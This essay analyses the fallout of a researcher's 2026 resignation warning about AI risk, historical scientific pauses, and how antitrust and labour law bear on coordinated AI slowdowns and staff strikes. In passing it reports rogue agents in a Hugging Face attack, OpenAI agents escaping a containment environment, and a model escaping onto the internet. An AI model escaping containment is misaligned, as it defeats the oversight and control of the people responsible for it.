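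These explanations are compatible, but they leave out differences between the messages. Coxon made a simple accusation against two famous companies, while Sharma wrote about many crises. Coxon had also given up his Anthropic equity, and senior colleagues quickly backed him. Someone planning a resignation could copy his clarity and arrange press coverage in advance, but could not control how receptive the public would be.

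### The month after the post

- 8 September: Coxon's thread drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026).
- 9 September: Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on the talk show *The View* that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, called for a special session of Congress on AI.
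- 10 September: Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported that the speakers would include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI. In Britain a former Treasury minister had by then called for a treaty on superintelligence.
- 11 September: dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, most of them Democrats, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.
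- 12 September: Amodei published his essay on pacing, and Altman and Musk supported him within hours.
- 13–14 September: Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, rejected an emergency session. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, demanded a classified briefing, The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported.
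- 15 September: TIME magazine published *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), about the alarm in the industry and the struggle to act on it.
- 16 September: Sanders held his briefing. Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress had perhaps a year to act. John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026).
- 25 September: Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google.
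- 29 September: the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House accord. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation.
- 5 October: Coxon, Kokotajlo and four AI companies gave evidence to the New York City Council.

Coxon did not clearly cause the later resignations, such as those of O'Callahan, David Robinson and Sofia Liguori. O'Callahan had chosen his date beforehand, and Liguori left mainly over military work, which Coxon had not mentioned. Coxon's example may have made it easier for such people to leave publicly, but too few left afterwards to disrupt a company.

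### Meetings without a law

Lawmakers became easier to reach. Nate Soares used to struggle to get their attention. In an account Mowshowitz quotes, Soares says he went to Washington to meet one representative and about six came through the room, frantically asking how much time was left and what to do. Around the end of September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI. An observer Mowshowitz quotes thought nearly all the senators understood the issue and wanted new legislation and stricter liability quickly.

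But Coxon had not asked Congress for a particular law. Fortune quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting" because he gave no specific examples of negligence that anyone could correct. She feared that public alarm would produce terrible policy. Politicians mostly responded by promoting ideas they already had. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, called the post "exhibit number 739" for his bill to require an off switch in powerful AI systems. Sanders used it to promote his proposed ban on superintelligence.

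Several proposals then ran into ordinary obstacles:

- Three House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the recess until Congress had passed meaningful measures, according to TRT Haber's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisinde yapay zekaya ilişkin endişeler nedeniyle oturumların sürdürülmesi çağrısı*. The House went home anyway.
- Senator Kennedy tried to hurry through his own bill for an off switch, but Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it.
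- Senators from both parties discussed a bill on catastrophic risks. OpenAI was the company most supportive of the talks, according to Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. Cruz said it was still unclear whether the two parties would agree.

Some Democrats were not persuaded either. One senior committee member told Solender that Coxon was wrong, but supported a special committee on AI partly because the member's staff would then not have to learn about the subject.

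The House had only four working days between its summer recess and the November elections, so a new law that autumn was always unlikely. The fairer test will be whether lawmakers who made promises in September keep them in 2027.

### What voters wanted and what they voted on

Public opinion mostly favoured restraint. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reported a Quinnipiac University survey in which nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails for AI. David Shor, a Democratic pollster quoted by Mowshowitz, found that 64% thought AI could threaten humanity's survival.

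Politicians also want to know whether voters care enough about an issue to change their vote, which pollsters call salience. Shor said the salience of AI had risen as much in a week as in the previous year, but it still ranked only 22nd of the 39 issues he tracked. In October, Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. That placed it 11th of 16 issues, and the economy came first with 84%. AI was very important to 54% of voters who supported Democratic candidates and 34% of those who supported Republicans.

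A Republican leader could therefore oppose new rules that most people wanted without expecting to lose many votes over it. In November, a headline in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* said that the midterms had favoured candidates who backed AI regulation. But those candidates also differed from their opponents on the economy and much else, so we can't tell from the results how many votes the issue of AI changed.

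### Coxon, the Hugging Face attack and the July letter

OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack seven weeks before Coxon resigned, and the employees' open letter followed at the end of July. If either had been enough to prompt Congress to act, we would expect signs by early September. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) found few on 4 September, four days before Coxon's post. The Senate was still in recess, and politicians were busy with other matters.

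Irwin's article is a useful but limited baseline. Detailed reports on the attack had appeared only on 26 August. Sanders and Greg Casar had already announced their proposed ban on superintelligence, so it can't be credited to Coxon. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor had also proposed their bill in response to the attack, and SBS attributes the revival of the cross-party talks to the Hugging Face attack too.

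The attack gave politicians something specific to discuss. In *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, the reporter Huo (2026) was asked why warnings sounded different in 2026 and pointed first to the year's rogue agents. At the Senate hearing, Josh Hawley displayed a slide about Hugging Face, and by all accounts the senators already knew the details. Coxon's resignation seems to have given them a reason to discuss the attack that month, when it might otherwise have remained a subject for specialists for longer. Coxon might have had the same audience as Sharma if the attack hadn't happened.

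The July letter probably had the smallest public effect of the three. It asked only for tools, and nobody gave anything up by signing it. It may have mattered more inside the industry by showing staff how many colleagues shared their concerns.

The effects on the companies are harder to isolate. Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon's post, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #81* that the chief executives' calls for a slowdown also added to the public attention. But Anthropic had already called in June for the option of a joint slowdown, and Amodei had signed the July letter, so he would probably have published something similar eventually. Coxon may have affected the timing of the essay and made it awkward for Altman to disagree.

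Coxon's resignation cannot explain most of the year's pauses. Three of the five began before he resigned, and OpenAI's pause in September came after a model escaped onto the internet. Public pressure may have contributed to Anthropic's delay in November, but so may the company's worries about the speed of its own research.

### Pressure from outside the companies

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, thinks companies respond to several kinds of pressure that reinforce each other. Staff object or resign, journalists uncover what the public ought to know, experts explain why it is wrong, and campaigners make sure people notice. This is how OpenAI came to drop its exit terms in 2024. Kokotajlo's refusal to accept them would have achieved much less without the leaked documents and Vox's reporting.

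Wiblin describes a more recent example, Anthropic's draft federal bill. Critics attacked the company online for proposing to take powers over AI away from the states. Its head of federal affairs published a long defence, and Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. The company then agreed to rewrite part of the draft so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate off switches. As far as Wiblin could tell, the new version still would not let states halt the training of a dangerous model. He urged Anthropic's staff to keep objecting, because he thought the policy team might still change its mind.

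The companies give way fairly readily on things like wording and exit terms, but much less readily on who can stop them. They behaved similarly in New York. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to attend the council's hearing only after it threatened to subpoena them. Musk's company stayed away even after a subpoena. None of the four company witnesses could put a number on the risk of a cataclysm. Coxon told the hearing he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path.

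Opponents of data centres have held back far more investment. Lichtenberg cites a Data Center Watch count which found that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who belong to different parties and had both welcomed the industry, later moved to pause or restrict construction. Most of the opponents worry about electricity bills, noise and the environment, not extinction. A town can refuse permission for a data centre but has no equivalent power over a training run.

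Outsiders can also try to reduce the supply of recruits. *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* asked Wiblin's organisation to stop advertising OpenAI's vacancies. A careers website can't stop people from applying to a famous company, but many of its readers are among those most likely to care about safety. If they stay away, OpenAI might hire just as many people, but less careful ones.

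### The biologists who stopped

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that could cause tumours into a common gut bacterium. Colleagues feared that the bacterium might escape and infect people, so he put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including those that would make bacteria resistant to new antibiotics or add genes from tumour viruses.

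Researchers postponed the experiments, and nobody is known to have broken the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to its risk, such as sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that would die outside them. In 1976 the American government turned this approach into rules for the research it funded.

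The biologists had no inspectors, and whoever obeyed might lose a famous discovery to a rival. In other ways their task was much easier than a pause in AI:

- The people who asked for the pause ran the laboratories. AI researchers have to persuade their managers, who answer to investors.
- The letter named particular experiments, and biologists could do plenty of other work in the meantime. AI companies do not agree on what counts as capabilities research.
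- Public funders paid for most of the work and could attach conditions to their grants. No comparable funder pays for frontier models.
- The pause lasted about seven months and ended with a meeting that everybody expected.
- Biologists already knew several ways to contain bacteria. OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that should have held them, and nobody has an AI equivalent of a bacterium that dies outside the laboratory.

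Berg wrote in 2008 that it is too late for this kind of agreement once company scientists dominate a field. By his standard, AI researchers missed their best chance years ago, though they could still pause if their companies or governments agreed.

### The physicists who refused the money

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars. The programme aimed to develop defences against nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began to circulate a pledge not to seek or accept funding from it. They thought the system would not work as promised and would speed up the arms race. By May 1986 about 6,500 scientists and graduate students had signed, including more than half of the professors in the twenty leading physics departments.

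Most of the scientists who pledged to refuse money from Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative found it fairly easy to sign. They kept their jobs and could apply for other grants, and many had never wanted money from the programme. This also meant that their refusal did little to hold up the work. Defence contractors and government weapons laboratories did most of it, and officials said they had plenty of other applicants. Congress repeatedly gave the programme less than Reagan requested, although spending still rose for several years. The pledge may have helped to reduce the funding by showing that so many experts doubted the programme, but other technical criticism and worries about the budget could also explain the reductions.

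Researchers at frontier labs could withhold much more than these physicists could, because they do the essential work, but they would also have to give up far more. An AI pledge as easy to sign as the physicists' would have to come from people outside the labs, such as professors and doctoral students who promised never to take money or jobs from these labs. Thousands might sign, but the labs would notice only if the signers included the few hundred students they most wanted to hire.

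## What competition and labour law allow

Unlike the biologists who postponed their experiments in 1974, AI companies sell rival products, so an agreement among them to slow down could break American competition (antitrust) law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

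Judges condemn some agreements outright, without asking what effect they had. Lawyers call this the per se rule, and it covers competitors who simply fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason:

1. The person suing must show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, for example by raising prices or keeping better products off the market.
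2. The companies can answer that it also benefited competition, perhaps because they made something together that none could have made alone.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have had the same benefit.

The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output. If the court decided that the agreement did nothing but limit output, the firm thinks even a compelling safety argument would be unlikely to save it.

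Customers who win an antitrust case get three times their losses and can collect the whole sum from any one party to the agreement. If a three-month pause cost customers $1 billion, one company could owe the full $3 billion. Executives can also go to prison for up to ten years, though prosecutors normally bring criminal charges only for price-fixing and similar schemes.

### Why danger to the public is not a defence

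The main obstacle to a safety agreement is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to inferior work and endanger the public. The trial court rejected this argument without examining whether competitive bidding made buildings less safe, and the Supreme Court agreed. The Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because the rule of reason doesn't allow a defence that competition itself is unreasonable.

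AI companies that said competition was making them lower their safety standards would be repeating the engineers' argument. A better argument is that customers can't judge a model's safety, and that a common standard helps them compare products. The Court left some room for this, since it accepted that ethical rules can promote competition. But this argument supports a shared test better than a pause, and it hardly applies to a disaster that kills people who were never customers.

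Lawyers disagree about how broadly the 1978 ruling applies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of experts about AI companies that agree to slow down. One thought the ruling arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition, while another thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation.

### Four kinds of cooperation

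A joint pause carries the most legal risk. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to train larger models for three months, customers would wait longer for better models, and none of the three would fear losing customers to the others. The companies could say they were using the time for alignment research, but a court might ask why they had to agree to stop training when each could have done that research without an agreement.

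A shared testing standard is usually lawful, but companies can abuse one. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had helped pack a standards meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that an AI company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it. The legally safest arrangement would let any developer take the test and let each company decide how to respond to the result. If the companies promised not to release a model that failed, the standard would be more useful but also closer to a joint pause.

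Companies can exchange some safety information fairly confidently. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that sharing technical details of cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. By analogy, OpenAI could tell its rivals how its agents escaped. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, companies come closer to breaking antitrust law when they discuss release dates, capabilities or spending on training. But companies in a joint slowdown would most need to know what the others were training. An embedded evaluator could keep the details secret and confirm only that each company was within its limit, but this wouldn't make an illegal limit lawful.

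Companies can also jointly ask the government to slow them all down. In 1961 the Supreme Court protected railways that had campaigned together for laws against competing road hauliers. But companies can't agree to stop work until they get the law they want. In 1990 the Court ruled against a boycott by lawyers in Washington who had refused to take new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees.

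Article 101 of the European Union's main treaty forbids agreements that limit "technical development", unless they bring benefits that consumers share, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An agreement to pause AI development would be meant to reduce harm, but the companies would still have to prove that it met Article 101's conditions for an exemption.

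### What the companies say they need

In September Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", The Indian Express reported in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been discussing safety for several weeks and needed no waiver. Both may be right, because talking about hazards is much safer legally than agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

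Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said on 17 September that any frontier lab could have a meeting but that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. His remark made antitrust law look a little like an excuse. However, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

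Officials from both parties doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said that the law doesn't prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". This suggests that companies may share information about threats, but it doesn't establish that rivals may agree to stop training.

### Lawful routes to a slowdown

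A company may slow down alone, and its rivals may copy it as long as there is no agreement between them. Inviting them to do so is riskier. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons, told investors the terms on which the company would stop undercutting its main competitor. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although nobody had accepted it, and Valassis settled in 2006. Geoffrey Irving's limited unilateral pause also includes a public invitation. A company could reduce the risk by announcing only its own pause and the safety reasons for it, but then its rivals might not know that joining would prolong the pause.

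**Standards bodies.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures and standards organisations under the rule of reason, which weighs their effects on competition, and it limits the damages they can face. It doesn't generally cover an agreement that restricts members' research outside the venture, as a pause would. The protection for standards organisations also doesn't extend to the companies that take part in them.

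**Advance guidance.** Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter saying whether the department currently intends to challenge it. Most of the Chamber's experts rejected an exemption but welcomed such guidance. A letter would not stop customers or state governments from suing, though a court might find it persuasive. There is little general guidance. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and were still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September Woodward was considering an update to the 2014 statement on cyber threats. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

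**A statutory exemption.** In July Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that they presented mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) doesn't mention slowing down. Yet the text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI. The companies would have to:

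- notify the Justice Department first, describing the risk and the proposed restriction
- act in good faith, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any purpose except reducing that risk
- prove their good faith and their purpose if somebody sued them

The risks include weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and self-improving AI that could lead to either. Companies could pause soon after sending the notice, without waiting for permission. But a company that also saved money by pausing might struggle to prove its purpose was pure enough. The government could still obtain a court order against a pause that was likely to increase the overall risk. One of the listed risks is dangerous AI development by hostile countries, so officials could argue that the pause was helping China.

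*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports the bill, arguing that uncertainty about antitrust law could deter legitimate cooperation. Its progress is unclear. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to attach it to the annual defence bill, while Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relayed a report that it had already been attached. The House had passed its version of the defence bill, but in early November the Senate had not begun to debate its own, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. If the exemption doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

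**Government action.** A company that slows down because a law requires it to is not conspiring with anyone, so Amodei's proposed waiting period would raise no antitrust problem if Congress imposed it. The President can also sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* explains that the Attorney General must find that the agreement is necessary for national defence and that nothing less restrictive would work. Trump has authorised the procedure for munitions and nuclear energy. It could probably cover an AI slowdown too, but he would have to want one.

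### Which employees may act together

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court sided with seven workers whose employer had fired them for walking out of a freezing machine shop. Two researchers who jointly ask for a larger safety team because theirs is overworked should have the same protection. If the company fires them anyway, they can usually win back their jobs and lost pay, but the case may take years, so this remedy offers little to someone who expects AI to replace her in 2027.

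The Act excludes supervisors, who have authority to use independent judgement in hiring, dismissing, disciplining or assigning other people, or in directing their work. Under a 2006 ruling by the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, somebody who spends as little as 10–15% of her time on such duties can count as a supervisor. The Act also excludes independent contractors and managers who make company policy. A researcher who leads a pretraining team might therefore have enormous leverage but no protection, while an ordinary engineer on her team would be covered.

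### Strikes over catastrophic risk

Employees have the most protection when their demands concern their own working conditions. A strike over the use of AI to replace researchers is clearly connected to their jobs, but a strike over the danger to humanity is much harder to defend. In 2004 the Board refused to protect two nurses who had called a state hotline about the heat in a nursing home, because they were worried about the residents and not about their own conditions. Researchers could argue that an AI catastrophe would kill them too, but Alexander expects that argument to fail because the catastrophe would also kill everyone else.

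Another section of labour law protects people who stop work because of "abnormally dangerous conditions". They need objective evidence of danger at their workplace, so the section is more likely to cover a walkout over a gas leak than one over a forecast about superintelligence. Researchers could instead demand whistleblower protection or a say in safety staffing, which affect them as employees and could also reduce the wider risk.

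Staff should also be careful about what they say in public. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had distributed leaflets criticising their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. Staff who call their employer's model dangerous would be at less risk of dismissal if they explained how the criticism related to a workplace demand.

American law also generally doesn't protect employees who stay at work and draw their pay but refuse part of the job. This would be a problem for American employees who copied the "research strikes" that DeepMind's London staff have discussed. In Alexander's strike pact, OpenAI's researchers would be legally safer stopping work completely than refusing only to build the looped transformer.

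Even workers who strike lawfully may not get their jobs back when the strike ends. Since 1938 American companies have been able to hire permanent replacements for people striking over pay or conditions. Those strikers remain employees and can return when suitable jobs become vacant. A company must give jobs back to workers who strike over its illegal acts, such as firing organisers.

### Deals between staff at different companies

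Alexander claims that deals between staff bodies attract less antitrust scrutiny than deals between companies, which is true of ordinary labour disputes. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, human labour "is not a commodity", and in 1941 the Supreme Court exempted unions from antitrust law when they act in their own interest and don't combine with non-labour groups. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore agree to strike for better pay.

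Labour's exemption from antitrust law may not apply if employers help. In 1945 the Supreme Court denied it to a New York electricians' union that had worked with manufacturers and contractors to keep outside equipment off the local market. If Altman and Amodei quietly encouraged their employees to demand the same limit, customers could argue that the staff pact disguised an agreement between the companies. Each company would be at less legal risk if it settled separately with its own staff and made no promise to the other.

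The exemption is strongest for agreements about wages, hours and working conditions, and an agreement about which models to build looks more like an agreement about the product. Contractors have less protection than employees. The Washington lawyers lost in 1990 partly because they were independent businesses. The FTC published its interpretation of the exemption in January 2025, but an agency can't create an exemption that Congress has not passed. Alexander accepts that his two-lab example may be close to the legal limit.

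Labour law also forbids secondary boycotts, in which a labour organisation puts pressure on one employer to make it stop dealing with another. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo. In one 1982 case, the Supreme Court held that a federal court could not order them back to work just because their motive was political. In another that year, it ruled that their boycott was illegal because it hurt neutral American companies.

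Alexander's pact probably avoids this rule, because Anthropic's employees would be striking against Anthropic over what Anthropic built. The rule would apply if Google's staff went on strike to make Google stop selling computing power to Anthropic, and Anthropic could then sue the organisation behind the strike for its losses. Calling that organisation a research council wouldn't exempt it, because the rule covers any employee group that exists partly to deal with employers over working conditions.

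### What binds people who leave

People who resign must still keep their former employer's secrets. A 2016 federal law lets them disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected breach of the law. It doesn't let them send a model's design to a journalist or an outside safety researcher.

Promises not to criticise a company are harder to enforce. OpenAI gave up enforcing its non-disparagement terms in 2024 under public pressure. The National Labor Relations Board ruled in 2023 that employers may not offer ordinary employees severance agreements with broad bans on criticism, though the ruling doesn't protect supervisors and a later Board can reverse it. California law also prevents severance agreements from stopping people discussing unlawful acts at work. But it gives employees who resign no right to unvested shares, whatever their reasons for leaving.

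California law voids contracts that restrain anyone from a lawful profession, including nearly all non-compete clauses, so an unhappy researcher there can leave for a rival or start her own lab. For the same reason, if the signers of a mass resignation pledge promised each other to stay out of frontier AI, a court would probably refuse to enforce that promise.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, forbids large developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The law protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and only if they report to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. A federal bill described in The American Prospect's *Empowering Big Tech Whistleblowers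 Gets a Senate Boost* (2025) would offer reinstatement and back pay to AI whistleblowers and strike down restrictive secrecy agreements.

Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company went public. Federal law bars public companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud on shareholders to their managers, Congress or a federal agency. An engineer who believed that Anthropic had lied to investors about its safety work could use this law even if SB 53 did not cover her job. But neither law would be likely to protect a pretraining researcher who posted a warning like Coxon's on X while still employed.
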